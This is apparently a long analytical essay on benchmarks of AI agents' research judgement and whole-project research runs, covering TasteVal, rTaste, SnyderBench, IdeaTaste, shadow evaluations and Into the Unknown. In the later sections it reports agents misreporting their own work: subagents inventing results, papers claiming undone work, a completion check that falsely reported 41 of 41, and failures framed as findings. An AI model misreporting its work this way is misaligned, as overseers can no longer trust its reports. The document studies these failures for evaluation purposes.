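The best models did well on TasteVal despite rarely checking how much scores varied between identical runs. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure this variation, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

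Rarely repeating experiments does little harm on these tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn designed the scoring to have little noise, and they reran 24 experiments nine times each to estimate the remaining noise. It was about a fifth of the typical change in score between one experiment and the next, so a large gain was usually real. In a field where chance variation is as large as the effects, an agent that rarely repeated experiments would get many spurious results.

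They also tested whether models could predict an experiment's score from its description and the earlier results in the run. On 1,173 experiments, the models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the minimum error that chance allows. This foresight is useful because an agent doesn't have to spend GPU time on an experiment whose outcome it can predict.

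None of the winning ideas was new. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5 search the literature and classify 540 of the models' final submissions. Some followed a known recipe, some combined published components, and a few modified a component, but none contained a component that was absent from the literature. Neither did any of the experts' submissions, of which 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined components and 8% modified one. The result is therefore better evidence of what it takes to win on these tasks than of a difference between models and people.

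### Ranking experiments before any of them run

TasteVal gives the Researcher a problem, while in rTaste, Kanke let agents choose their own. Six models each received seven papers on language processing from August and September 2026 and their code. For each paper, they proposed five small experiments that might suggest a direction for a larger study. Each model did this once as a single agent and once as a team of two proposers, a critic and a leader. One single-agent run failed, which left 415 experiments.

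For each experiment, the agent set a threshold in advance, such as a difference of at least five percentage points between two methods. It estimated the probability that the result would pass the threshold, and it ranked its five experiments by how worthwhile they were. Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol then tried to run every experiment on one GPU for at most 45 minutes. Running the low-ranked experiments too can show whether the agent ranked any worthwhile ones too low. All but three of the experiments produced a result.

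Three models then audited the results and judged 194 of the 415 experiments sound and valuable. Two models that searched the literature found no close earlier work on those 194. In a later review, models rated only 73 of the 194 as going beyond the paper in a way few researchers would have thought of. The table shows large differences in the kinds of experiments each model proposed.

| Model | Sound, valuable and new, out of five (alone / team) | Beyond the paper and not obvious | Passed own threshold |
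|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.6 / 3.3 | 42 of 70 | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.0 / 3.7 | 42 of 70 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 / 3.1 | 10 of 65 | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.4 / 2.9 | 7 of 70 | 55% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.7 / 2.0 | 13 of 70 | 29% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.1 / 1.0 | 12 of 70 | 38% |

An agent can choose good experiments and still have a low pass rate. Astra and Sol usually set a stricter test by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval, rather than the estimate itself, to clear the threshold. On one paper, four sets of proposals included the same basic experiment, and the reviewers thought all four results supported the hypothesis. Three passed a threshold of five points, but the fourth failed because its agent had set the threshold at eight. Half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold still provided useful evidence, mostly against the hypothesis.

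The agents were much less impressive at choosing among their own proposals. Their top-ranked experiment was the one the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But it beat the experiment the agent had written down first by only 3 percentage points (95% interval −8 to 15). Ranking may therefore help somewhat, but seven papers are too few to show it. The top-ranked experiment was also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

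The agents seem to have ranked experiments largely in the order they wrote them. They ranked the first experiment highest 47% of the time, and it was often the obvious one. Kanke had the six models list ten follow-ups to each paper without searching the literature, and 61% of the experiments written first appeared on one of these lists, compared with 35% of those written fifth. On one paper, the four larger models all began with the same check of a correctness argument, both alone and in teams. An agent that favours safe experiments will be right more often but learn less from each one, and the top-ranked experiments did pass their thresholds more often than the bottom-ranked ones (47% against 29%).

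Designing an experiment gave the agents no clear advantage in predicting its result either. Their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, better than the 0.240 from always predicting the average pass rate on the other papers. A fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five plans did about as well, although the designer had also read the code and searched the literature. Averaging the forecasts of all six models gave a score of 0.179.

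These results depend on models' judgement, which is itself in question. Two of the three auditors, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were also being tested, and all three knew how the experiments had turned out. When Kanke had another model plant defects in ten experiments, the auditors caught eight and raised no false alarms on the originals. They agreed fairly well on research value but poorly on whether an experiment had followed its plan, and the two models that judged novelty often disagreed. The auditors also preferred obvious follow-ups and experiments that passed their thresholds. If the agents share those preferences, even the 38% may overstate how well they choose experiments.

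rTaste has no human baseline, so it can't show that researchers would rank experiments better. The agents also knew that all five experiments would run, so nothing depended on their rankings. An agent with only enough budget to run its top choices might rank the experiments more carefully.

### Good designs for questions of doubtful value

SnyderBench separates the quality of a study's design from the value of its question. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. As examples of good taste, they gave the models summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist who supervised Hall's doctorate. Graders, some of them doctoral students in American politics and others language models, then compared each proposal with a condensed version of a Snyder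 paper without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly and, separately, which proposal would teach more about something important.

Older models usually proposed comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that had not. Such states differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the policy's effect. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Nearly all new frontier models since January 2026 have beaten Snyder's designs more than half the time. These models look for natural experiments, in which an accident of law or timing affects similar people or places differently. *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (DoNews, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate as 93%.

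The questions improved far less. According to DoNews, Fable 5.1 was the only model whose questions clearly beat Snyder's, and no OpenAI model won at least half of its comparisons. GPT-6.2 Astra did worse on questions than some cheaper models, though its designs were excellent.

The models had two advantages in the design comparison. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and methods have advanced since. The published studies also had to use data that existed, while a proposal can assume that suitable data will be available. But models from before 2026 had the same advantages and usually lost, so the improvement between generations is probably real.

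The result on questions is harder to interpret because the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that the value of a political science question may not be a stable quality that a model could learn to recognise. If so, a success rate near 50% could reflect noisy grading as well as weak questions. Noise can't easily explain rates well below 50%, though, since random grades would favour the models as often as Snyder. The graders may have shared a preference for established political science, or the models may really have chosen duller questions.

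### Comparing proposals with what researchers did next

Zhong and colleagues judged agents' research ideas against what whole research communities chose to study, instead of asking graders which ideas were best. In IdeaTaste, agents wrote proposals in four areas of computer science and could search only papers published up to the end of 2025. Zhong and colleagues compared more than 90,000 proposals with papers published between January and August 2026.

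A language model summarised each paper or proposal under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model checked under which headings a human paper matched the proposals most similar to it. Rarer matches count for more, so a heading under which a fraction p of human papers match another human paper has a weight of −log₂ p. In machine-learning systems, 28% of human papers shared a problem with another and 4% shared an approach, which gives problem a weight of 1.8 and approach a weight of 4.6.

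Researchers often work on different things, so even human papers matched one another on only 11% to 14% of this weighted total. The agents' proposals averaged 18% of that human level on ideas and 26% on the literature they cited. Making the set of proposals up to 17 times larger improved these results little. The proposals matched the problems and motivations in human papers much more often than they matched the approaches.

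For example, some language models use only a few of their many parts for each word, and loading those parts into fast memory takes time. In a 2026 paper, researchers retrained the component that selects the parts so that it would reuse recent ones. One AI proposal described the same approach and counted as a match. Another proposal was to leave the model unchanged and predict which parts it would need next, so as to load them early. It counted as a mismatch, but it might work just as well.

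Matching human ideas is therefore a poor measure of merit on its own. Llama 4 Scout, an older model, matched more human ideas than any other model but received by far the lowest ratings from expert reviewers. The agents were also at a disadvantage, because the 2026 papers could draw on discoveries made after the agents' literature cutoff.

The reviewers' ratings are better evidence that the proposals were weaker. Eleven reviewers scored 96 proposals and 96 human papers from 2026 without being told the source. On a scale of 0 to 100, the proposals scored 4 points lower on presentation, 11 points lower on overall rating and 20 points lower on expected success. For proposals that matched no human paper, the gap in expected success was 26 points, so these were not generally good ideas that people had overlooked. But the human ideas had already survived testing and led to papers, while nobody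 had tested the proposals. The reviewers also recognized 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, which may have affected their scores.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents are better at finding a direction than at working out how to pursue it. Hall and Myers seem to have found the opposite. The two tests differ in field and in what they reward, and a design can be convincing without being the one researchers would have chosen. The models also differed, as IdeaTaste tested mostly small or inexpensive ones and none of the leading models in TasteVal.

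### A fixed goal and a quick score

The success on TasteVal is compatible with the weaker results elsewhere because the tests require different kinds of choice. In TasteVal, someone else has already chosen the goal and expressed it as a score. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run, so a bad idea typically used less than two hours of GPU time, and the next score helped it correct its approach. In rTaste, the agents had to commit to five experiments before seeing any result. In SnyderBench and IdeaTaste, they ran no experiments and had no score that could show whether a question was worth asking.

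Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation by hiding the scoring method and validation data on four tasks. The multiplier for Opus 5 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that for Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant, and the experts never tried this version, so their results might have fallen as much. Both models usually built their own test sets. Opus 5 often used public data similar to what it guessed was in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the final score poorly. Building a good measure of progress is a skill that the ordinary version of TasteVal doesn't require.

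Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using supervision from a weaker one, which they describe as a well-specified problem. But when Baig and colleagues asked models to predict which safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer, the best model scored only 60%.

Besides differences in feedback, models may look worse at choosing questions partly because people disagree about the answers. They did in SnyderBench, whereas a test score leaves little room for dispute. TasteVal is the only one of these tests in which people and models attempted the same task under the same limits. It shows that the best models can now pursue a given goal more efficiently than a good expert. The other tests give little evidence that the models can choose the goal, but they don't show how much better people would do.

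## What happens when an agent runs a whole research project?

A research project calls for all of these judgements in turn, and an early mistake often doesn't show up in any score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in August 2026, Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on two whole projects, using a method they call shadow evaluation. For each project, they gave an agent the central question of a NeurIPS submission that was not yet public. The researchers who wrote that submission then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

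The graders rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

### Two questions and six days

The first question, called Personas, was about controlling a language model's character. Fine-tuning a model to be more cheerful shifts its weights, the numbers it learned in training, in a particular direction. The agent had to find out whether such directions could be measured and combined, and whether they affected behaviour that the fine-tuning didn't target.

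The second question was about TabPFN and similar models, which take labelled rows from a table and predict the labels of new rows without further training. Their accuracy can fall without warning when the new rows differ from the labelled ones. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops, but not when the data changes harmlessly. The alarm had to work without the new rows' labels and use a property of these models that others lack.

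Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each had $3,000 in model credits, additional credits for renting GPUs, its own computer and access to the web. Each could check its remaining time and money, and delegate work to subagents, which are copies of the model with their own instructions. The agents had five days, and Kirgis and colleagues added a sixth when both submitted papers that their own reviews still rejected. People also fixed a bug in the scaffold and asked for more readable drafts, but gave no advice on the research.

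Agents in pilot runs settled on an approach too early, so the instructions required them to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough.

### The Personas run

The agent planned to explore for about 42 hours and compare three methods. It tried one, saw some encouraging results and stopped exploring after five hours.

The project's most ambitious aim was to show that a trait instilled by fine-tuning carries over to behaviour the model wasn't trained on. The agent found no such effect in an early test and dropped the idea within ten hours of starting. It then used much more computing power to confirm the negative result on Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and on Llama 3.

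The data were weak. The agent picked five traits by hand: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. The training sets were small, and the agent wrote the text itself or had a model generate it. It measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list. A model fine-tuned on cheerful text will use cheerful words, so this measure could exaggerate how well the method worked.

A subagent that saw only the finished paper gave the first full draft 3 out of 10. The agent ran stronger experiments in response, including a fair comparison with a rival technique that steers a model's internal signals while it runs. The comparison overturned the paper's main claim, and the agent conceded in the final version that changing the weights worked no better than steering. On the extra day, the agent spent nine hours testing a new method, which also failed. It finished with nearly two-thirds of its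 model credits unspent.

### The TabPFN run

The second agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It tested them mostly on real tables that it had artificially altered. It used data with naturally occurring changes only at the end, to support a conclusion it had already reached.

After failing to build the alarm, the agent changed the goal. It argued that the model's internal signals offered no advantage, and recommended a simple alarm based on how confident the model is in its predictions. That alarm beat two published methods on the artificial changes, with an AUC of 0.76. On natural changes its AUC was only 0.60, and the paper did not compare it with the published methods there. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper for the original team, recognised the alarm as an existing method or part of one.

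The agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, and its own reviewer returned a weak reject each time. It stopped with two hours left and 59% of its model credits unspent.

The table gives the original authors' scores.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

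### Five failure modes

The team spent over a hundred hours reading the logs, according to Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They describe five recurring failures:

- Poor judgement about what makes research publishable. Both agents treated hand-picked or artificial data as adequate.
- Uncreative responses to a flawed design. The first ideas were good, and both sets of authors recognised some of their own early thinking in them. But once those ideas had failed, the agents found no new way to frame the question.
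- Failure to backtrack. The agents reran experiments and added checks, but never started again. Either could have handed the question to a fresh subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts.
- Poor awareness of resources. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.
- Instruction drift, meaning that the agents acknowledged rules early on and later ignored them. Both papers exceeded the page limit, and one agent never used the paid review it had been given.

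Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models misjudge time because they learned from human writing. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but doesn't seem to plan accordingly. Some members of the team thought the deeper cause of the failures was a lack of creativity, while others thought the agents had become locked into an early belief.

### How a failed test becomes a finding

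Both agents treated the failure of a weak test as a discovery. In the TabPFN paper, the agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no signal could help, which Nguyen called a "proof by example" fallacy. In Nguyen's experience those signals don't work, so the individual results were probably right and the mistake was in what the agent concluded from them.

Another claim in the same paper is a sound negative result. The agent reported that no alarm can detect a change in how labels depend on the data if the data look the same as before. This is true and needs no experiment. Without labels, the new rows are indistinguishable from harmless ones, so any alarm would sound equally often in both cases. No such argument supported the claim about internal signals.

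When there is no such argument, a negative result is only as good as the test's chance of detecting a success. Suppose an agent has six independent ideas, each with a 30% chance of working. It tests each one in an underpowered experiment, which detects a working idea only 20% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time. After a failed test, the chance that the idea works is

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 27%.

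The test hardly changes the odds that the idea works. After six such failures, there is still an 84% chance that at least one of the rejected ideas works. If the tests had 90% power, that chance would be 23%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a string of quick failures can provide almost no evidence even when it feels like a lot.

Repeating a weak test doesn't necessarily help. The Personas agent got the same negative result on several larger models, but it used the same kind of training data each time. David Africa, who reviewed that paper for the original team, thought the data were the main reason for the negative result. The agent was looking for effects such as emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful answers makes it behave badly in general. Such effects are hard to produce even with well-chosen data.

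Hasty rejection did more harm because both agents tested their most ambitious idea first. They discarded the ideas most worth pursuing and were left with the weakest.

### What the agents did with criticism

The agents had plenty of warning about problems in their papers. A subagent reviewed the finished paper, and the agents could also use three outside AI reviewing tools. The table compares some of the experts' criticisms with those in the agents' final reviews of their own papers.

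| Paper | Expert's criticism | Agent's own reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The traits look hand-picked | The traits are "the friendliest possible case" |
| Personas | The measure may be circular | A fixed word list may measure topic instead of verbosity |
| Personas | The training data are small and poorly justified | Training on a harmless tone would hardly be expected to cause harmful actions |
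| TabPFN | A few failures can't rule out every signal | Six hand-designed statistics can't show that there is no advantage |
| TabPFN | The agent rebuilt a rival method whose code is public | Beating rebuilt versions of rival methods is weaker evidence than beating the released code |

Across 15 rounds, this reviewer never accepted a paper. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper for stating its limitations so fully, but still gave it the lowest possible score because the caveats didn't improve a poor experiment.

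The reviews also mixed serious objections with many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. An agent can settle most of the comments with small edits, such as rewriting an unclear sentence, and still not address the main objection. A complaint that the traits are hand-picked, for example, calls for a new experiment.

When reviewers disagreed, both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, although it barely distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones in the ResearchArena study. The other reviewers were much more critical, and one pointed out that some results depended on a single run. Both agents still cited the favourable review in their final reports.

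Agents can respond better than this. Fujimura had a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, run five projects on questions it chose itself. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the drafts and reran each study. It reproduced the numbers in every draft and objected mainly to the interpretation. In one project, the agent tested whether satellite data improved the matching of similar wetlands. Scrambled data changed the results about as much as the real data did, but the abstract still called the change an improvement, which broke a rule the agent had set in advance. After the review, the agent withdrew the claim and reported that it had not established any improvement.

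The timing of criticism may matter too. Fujimura's agents also consulted another model, GPT-6 Astra, before they settled on a plan. The advice never changed which question they chose, but in every run it changed what they compared or measured. In one project, the agent had planned to check its results against a map made by another algorithm, but it switched to farmers' own declarations of what they grew. Improving the design takes little work at that stage, but once a reviewer sees a full draft, it means discarding days of work. Fujimura didn't test this explanation, and two outside AI reviewers still placed the resulting papers at or near workshop level and scored their novelty low.

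### Producing and checking research

Kirgis and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of a gap between producing research and checking it. The model could not design a convincing study, but the same model, as a reviewer, could identify much of what was wrong with it. This is plausible because a reviewer can object that five traits were chosen for convenience without knowing which traits would be better, whereas the researcher has to choose a principled set, build the data and run everything again, and may then find that the effect isn't there.

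If AI reviewers could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could train better research agents by rewarding them for the reviewers' approval, and the gap would close quickly. But the shadow evaluations can't show that the reviewers have this ability, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, because both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejected everything would have the same record, and one model in Hamroun's test came close to doing so. The 15 rounds add little evidence because they cover successive drafts of only two papers. To show that they can tell the difference, the reviewers would also have to rate some good papers higher, and the original authors' own papers are an obvious place to start.

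The reviewers' criticisms are better evidence of ability than their verdicts, because the criticisms included specific faults that the experts also found. But a long review has many chances to match an expert on something, and the reviewers didn't single out the faults that the experts considered most damaging. Their verdicts were also too generous, mostly weak rejects for papers that the experts rejected outright. An agent trained to satisfy such a reviewer might learn to write the thoroughly hedged papers that the reviewer almost accepts.

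### What the agents did well

The agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, kept rented GPUs working and wrote full papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, the TabPFN agent found the cause and fixed it. Before the runs, 9 of 11 coauthors had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve.

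The original researchers also liked a few things. Africa was interested that, in the Personas run, fine-tuning a model only on the style of misaligned answers didn't make it behave badly in general. In the formal review, Africa called this result significant, though only because it was unexpected.

The agents were also fairly honest. Kirgis and colleagues read the code and the raw model calls and found no significant reward hacking, which they define as hiding or misrepresenting experiments to support a more compelling conclusion. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. When a repeat of the TabPFN experiments on a second model seemed to reverse the negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Trehan and Chopra's agents had reported success despite clear failure, whereas these agents were cautious about positive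 results and gave up one attractive claim after another. However, they were far too trusting of negative results.

### Does the conclusion hold up?

The shadow evaluations covered only two papers, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. An agent that succeeded half the time would still fail both tests a quarter of the time. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) asked an agent running on GPT-5 to develop new methods for the problems of recent papers. It improved on the supplied baselines in only one of 15 evaluations, and was similarly impatient and overconfident in weak ideas. Yet in one run it beat the method of a paper that a leading conference had highlighted. The logs from the shadow evaluations are more informative, because they show the same mistakes recurring in the pilots, the main runs and a later repeat.

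The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Africa remarked, outside the formal review, that the Personas paper missed the point of the original one. The graders also coauthored the evaluation, and Kapoor and Narayanan are well known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. A blind reviewer might have given somewhat higher scores. But the main criticisms are about things anyone can check, such as which traits the agent chose, and AI reviewers with no stake in the outcome raised them too.

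No person attempted the questions under the same conditions. The original authors spent months on their papers and used far more GPU time for training. Six days may be too short for a good answer, although the original authors had helped set the budgets and the agents left much of them unused. The instructions also required a paper, with no option to report that the project had failed, which may have pushed the agents towards presenting their failures as findings.

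Cong Lu, who helped create the AI Scientist, objected in the *Nature* story that Huxiu republished that the agents had too few guardrails and that a more restrictive scaffold could easily solve some of the problems. Lu is surely right about page limits and the use of reviews, which a simple program can enforce, but it is less clear that a stricter scaffold would improve research design. The team had already required a long period of exploration, and the agents complied in form but explored little. After the pilots, the team also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold, and it made sweeping changes based on a single example, much as the research agents had done. The bug in OpenClaw interrupted the TabPFN run 14 times and the Personas run 5 times, but the two papers failed in similar ways.

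To test the objection, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The other agents had underspent, but this one used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing. It did find a dataset with natural changes, a clear improvement, and it registered its hypotheses in advance. But its experiments were again underpowered, and it again reported a negative result with no new contribution. OpenClaw is therefore unlikely to explain the main failures, though one repeat with little tuning can't rule out that a much better scaffold would avoid them.

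### Newer models

Kirgis and colleagues plan more shadow evaluations with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, but no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Two other groups have run related tests.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempts by recent frontier models achieved 15% of its gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. This failure is more surprising than those in the shadow evaluations, because progress was measurable, as in TasteVal. But agents could win TasteVal by combining published ideas, while matching this technique may have required a new one. Only one technique has been tested so far, so it is too early to tell.

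Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Into the Unknown*. Ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, supplied 15 problems that were unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. They also wrote the conditions a successful paper had to meet, which the agents saw in advance. Nine agents each attempted every problem with no time limit. GPT-6 Astra then judged each of the 135 papers, along with its code and logs, on integrity, completeness and whether it met the scientist's conditions.

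No paper passed all three, and 114 failed on integrity. The table shows the share of each agent's papers that passed. The other four agents, Claude Opus 5 and three open models, scored zero in every column.

| Agent | Integrity, every condition | Integrity, 90% of conditions | Completeness, 90% | Scientist's standard, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 87% | 53% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40% | 60% | 7% | 20% |
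| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27% | 60% | 27% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |

The overall score of zero partly reflects the strict rule. An agent that met each of 30 independent conditions 95% of the time would meet all 30 only about a fifth of the time. On the looser standard, Astra and Opus 5.5 are far ahead of Opus 4.8, the model in the shadow evaluations. Astra's lead may be inflated because it was grading its own papers.

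Opus 4.8 looks less honest here than it did in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. The text disagreed with the code in all 15 of its papers, and nine reported work that the agent hadn't done. The two findings may be compatible, because the integrity check also counts careless mismatches that don't make a result look better, and because Kirgis and colleagues had told their main agent to double-check its subagents' work.

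Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs and found that in 58 of them the agent was too lenient in checking its own work. Fable 5, for example, left four planned experiments out of its schedule and then wrote a program to check that everything had run. The program took its list from the same schedule, so it reported 41 out of 41 complete. In 34 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall instead of fixing it. Relaunching the agents up to five times to review their work didn't prevent such mistakes, and agents didn't do better on the problems where they worked longest. Unlike the agents in the shadow evaluations, these had the scientists' standard in writing, so they can't have made these mistakes only because they didn't know what counts as good research.

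## How should evaluators test judgement about results?

A test of judgement about results needs a set of results, a question about each one and an answer key. The answer key is the hardest part, because evaluators have to know which results are robust before they can score a model's answers.

### Four sources of ground truth

Evaluators have taken their answers from planted flaws, later replications, the outcomes of experiments and the opinions of experts.

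| Ground truth | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | Whether a judge notices a known fault and leaves sound work alone | How many of the faults in real research it would catch |
| Later replication | Whether a finding appears again in new data | Whether the explanation is right, or why a replication failed |
| Experimental outcomes | Which option did better when somebody tried it | Whether the lead was more than luck |
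| Expert opinion | What researchers find convincing or worthwhile | Whether they are right |

Tests with planted errors give the most certain answers, and models have quickly become better at finding these errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many errors automated checkers find in economics papers on the effects of policies. In early 2025, the first reasoning models found about 30%. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, found 99%. That last figure applies to papers with a single error, and detection gets worse when a paper contains several. It also covers only the kinds of error in the researchers' codebook, which they don't claim is complete. As Litvak notes, nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble the errors in real papers. A high score therefore shows that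 a checker can find known kinds of error, but a paper that passes may still contain others.

A replication can expose a fault that nobody thought to plant, but it can also repeat the original study's faults. Hullman (2026) points out in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* that if a machine-learning method beats its rivals only because test data leaked into its training, it will beat them again whenever somebody reruns the same procedure.

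Experimental outcomes are quicker to obtain. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) labelled the idea with the higher published benchmark score in each pair as the right answer. These labels don't depend on a reviewer's opinion, but a single published score may reflect luck or more careful tuning, in which case the test rewards a model for predicting a spurious gain. Kanke deleted each experiment's first results and reran its evaluation on a fresh machine. This guards against invented numbers but repeats any mistake in the code.

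Experts often disagree. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), 105 researchers compared AI-generated ideas, and two who saw the same pair agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time, with ties counting as half. Expert opinion may be the only standard available for deciding whether a study is worth doing, but it is a poor answer key for robustness, because the test has to separate robust results from results that merely convince people.

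### What automated reviewers should check

Hullman's position paper on AI review distinguishes two uses of automated checks. Integrity filtering checks that a paper is what it claims to be, meaning that the references exist, the text isn't plagiarised, and the code reproduces the reported numbers. Epistemic filtering uses signals such as replication, preregistration and robustness to changes of analysis to judge how good the science is. Hullman thinks current AI is well suited to integrity filtering but objects to epistemic filtering unless developers state what each signal is supposed to reveal and which decision it should inform.

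The objection is that none of these signals is necessary or sufficient for good science. A broad claim can fail to replicate even when a narrower version is true. Requiring preregistration can penalise exploratory work. When researchers analyse the same data in many defensible ways, the share of analyses that support a claim is not the probability that the claim is true, because the analyses are not a random sample and experts disagree about which ones to include.

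Hullman also uses a statistical model fitted to 100 psychology studies and their replications to calculate how much it helps a reviewer to know whether a result was significant and whether it replicated. The calculation treats wrongly flagging a finding and wrongly passing one as equally bad. If the reviewer wants to flag studies with a weak signal, meaning a true effect too small for the study to have had 80% power, flagging everything is right 79% of the time, because most studies in the model are weak. Knowing whether the original result was significant raises this to 84%, knowing whether it replicated raises it to 86%, and knowing both raises it to 92.5%. If the reviewer instead wants to flag effects that point in the wrong direction, flagging nothing is right 78% of the time, and neither piece of information improves on that.

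The replication has zero value for the reviewer's yes-or-no decision because the reported direction remains more likely right than wrong whatever the replication finds, so the decision never changes. The replication still carries information about direction, which a reviewer who stated a probability could use to improve it. The calculation therefore supports Hullman's claim that a signal has value only for a particular decision, and is a good reason to ask judges for probabilities instead of verdicts.

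### Benchmarks for reproduction, robustness and replication

The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* is a project to test agents on repeating published studies, reviewing research and making discoveries. It covers reproduction, robustness and replication, and the replication benchmark is the first to appear.

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage et al., 2026) uses 39 claims that human teams had tested in SCORE. Twenty met the teams' preregistered criteria for a successful replication and 19 did not. Some earlier benchmarks contained only reproducible papers, so an agent could get every verdict right by approving everything. In *ReplicatorBench*, the agent extracts the details of the original study, looks for new data, writes a plan, runs the analysis and decides whether the claim held. Agents running on GPT-5 and other OpenAI models designed and ran analyses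 well but struggled to find suitable data.

The benchmark awards partial credit at 3,128 checkpoints but has only 39 final verdicts, so an agent's score on the verdicts has a standard error of about 8 points when that score is near 50%.

Hullman criticises papers that treat replicability as a mark of quality, and lists ReplicatorBench among them. This criticism applies less to a test of agents than to a tool for screening papers, because the agent only has to report correctly whether a result met a stated criterion.

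The Center for Open Science is now building the robustness benchmark, which will test whether agents choose consistently among defensible analyses and give good reasons for their choices. A benchmark for reviewers will follow. For a human baseline, the Center plans to have expert teams assess some of the papers without knowing which ones other researchers are retesting. It also wants agents to predict outcomes that nobody has observed yet, so that they can't recall the answers.

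Even "reproduction" needs a precise definition in such a benchmark. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 64 recent articles in a leading psychology journal. Teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles from the authors' final datasets, but only 28.4% from the raw data. A benchmark that gives the agent a cleaned dataset skips the stage where many of the problems arise.

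### How many items a test needs

Small tests can't detect small differences between models. If a judge guesses on n pairs, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / n). With the 92 pairs in TASTE, that is 5.2 percentage points, so a guessing judge would usually score between 40% and 60%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, at the top of that range.

To have an 80% chance of telling a judge that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses, at the usual 5% threshold, a test needs

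n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194 pairs.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 92 pairs, the chance of detecting such a judge is only about 50%.

Ranking two models takes far more pairs. Suppose two models answer the same pairs, one is right 60% of the time and the other 55%, and on 30% of the pairs exactly one model is right. Detecting the difference with 80% power then takes about 940 pairs.

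These formulas assume that the pairs are independent. TASTE builds its 92 pairs from 50 proposals, so a model that misjudges one proposal can lose several points at once. Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten pairs because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166 pairs. Even with this limit, the true uncertainty is larger than 5.2 points. Evaluators can estimate it by resampling whole proposals instead of single pairs.

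### What noisy labels do to a score

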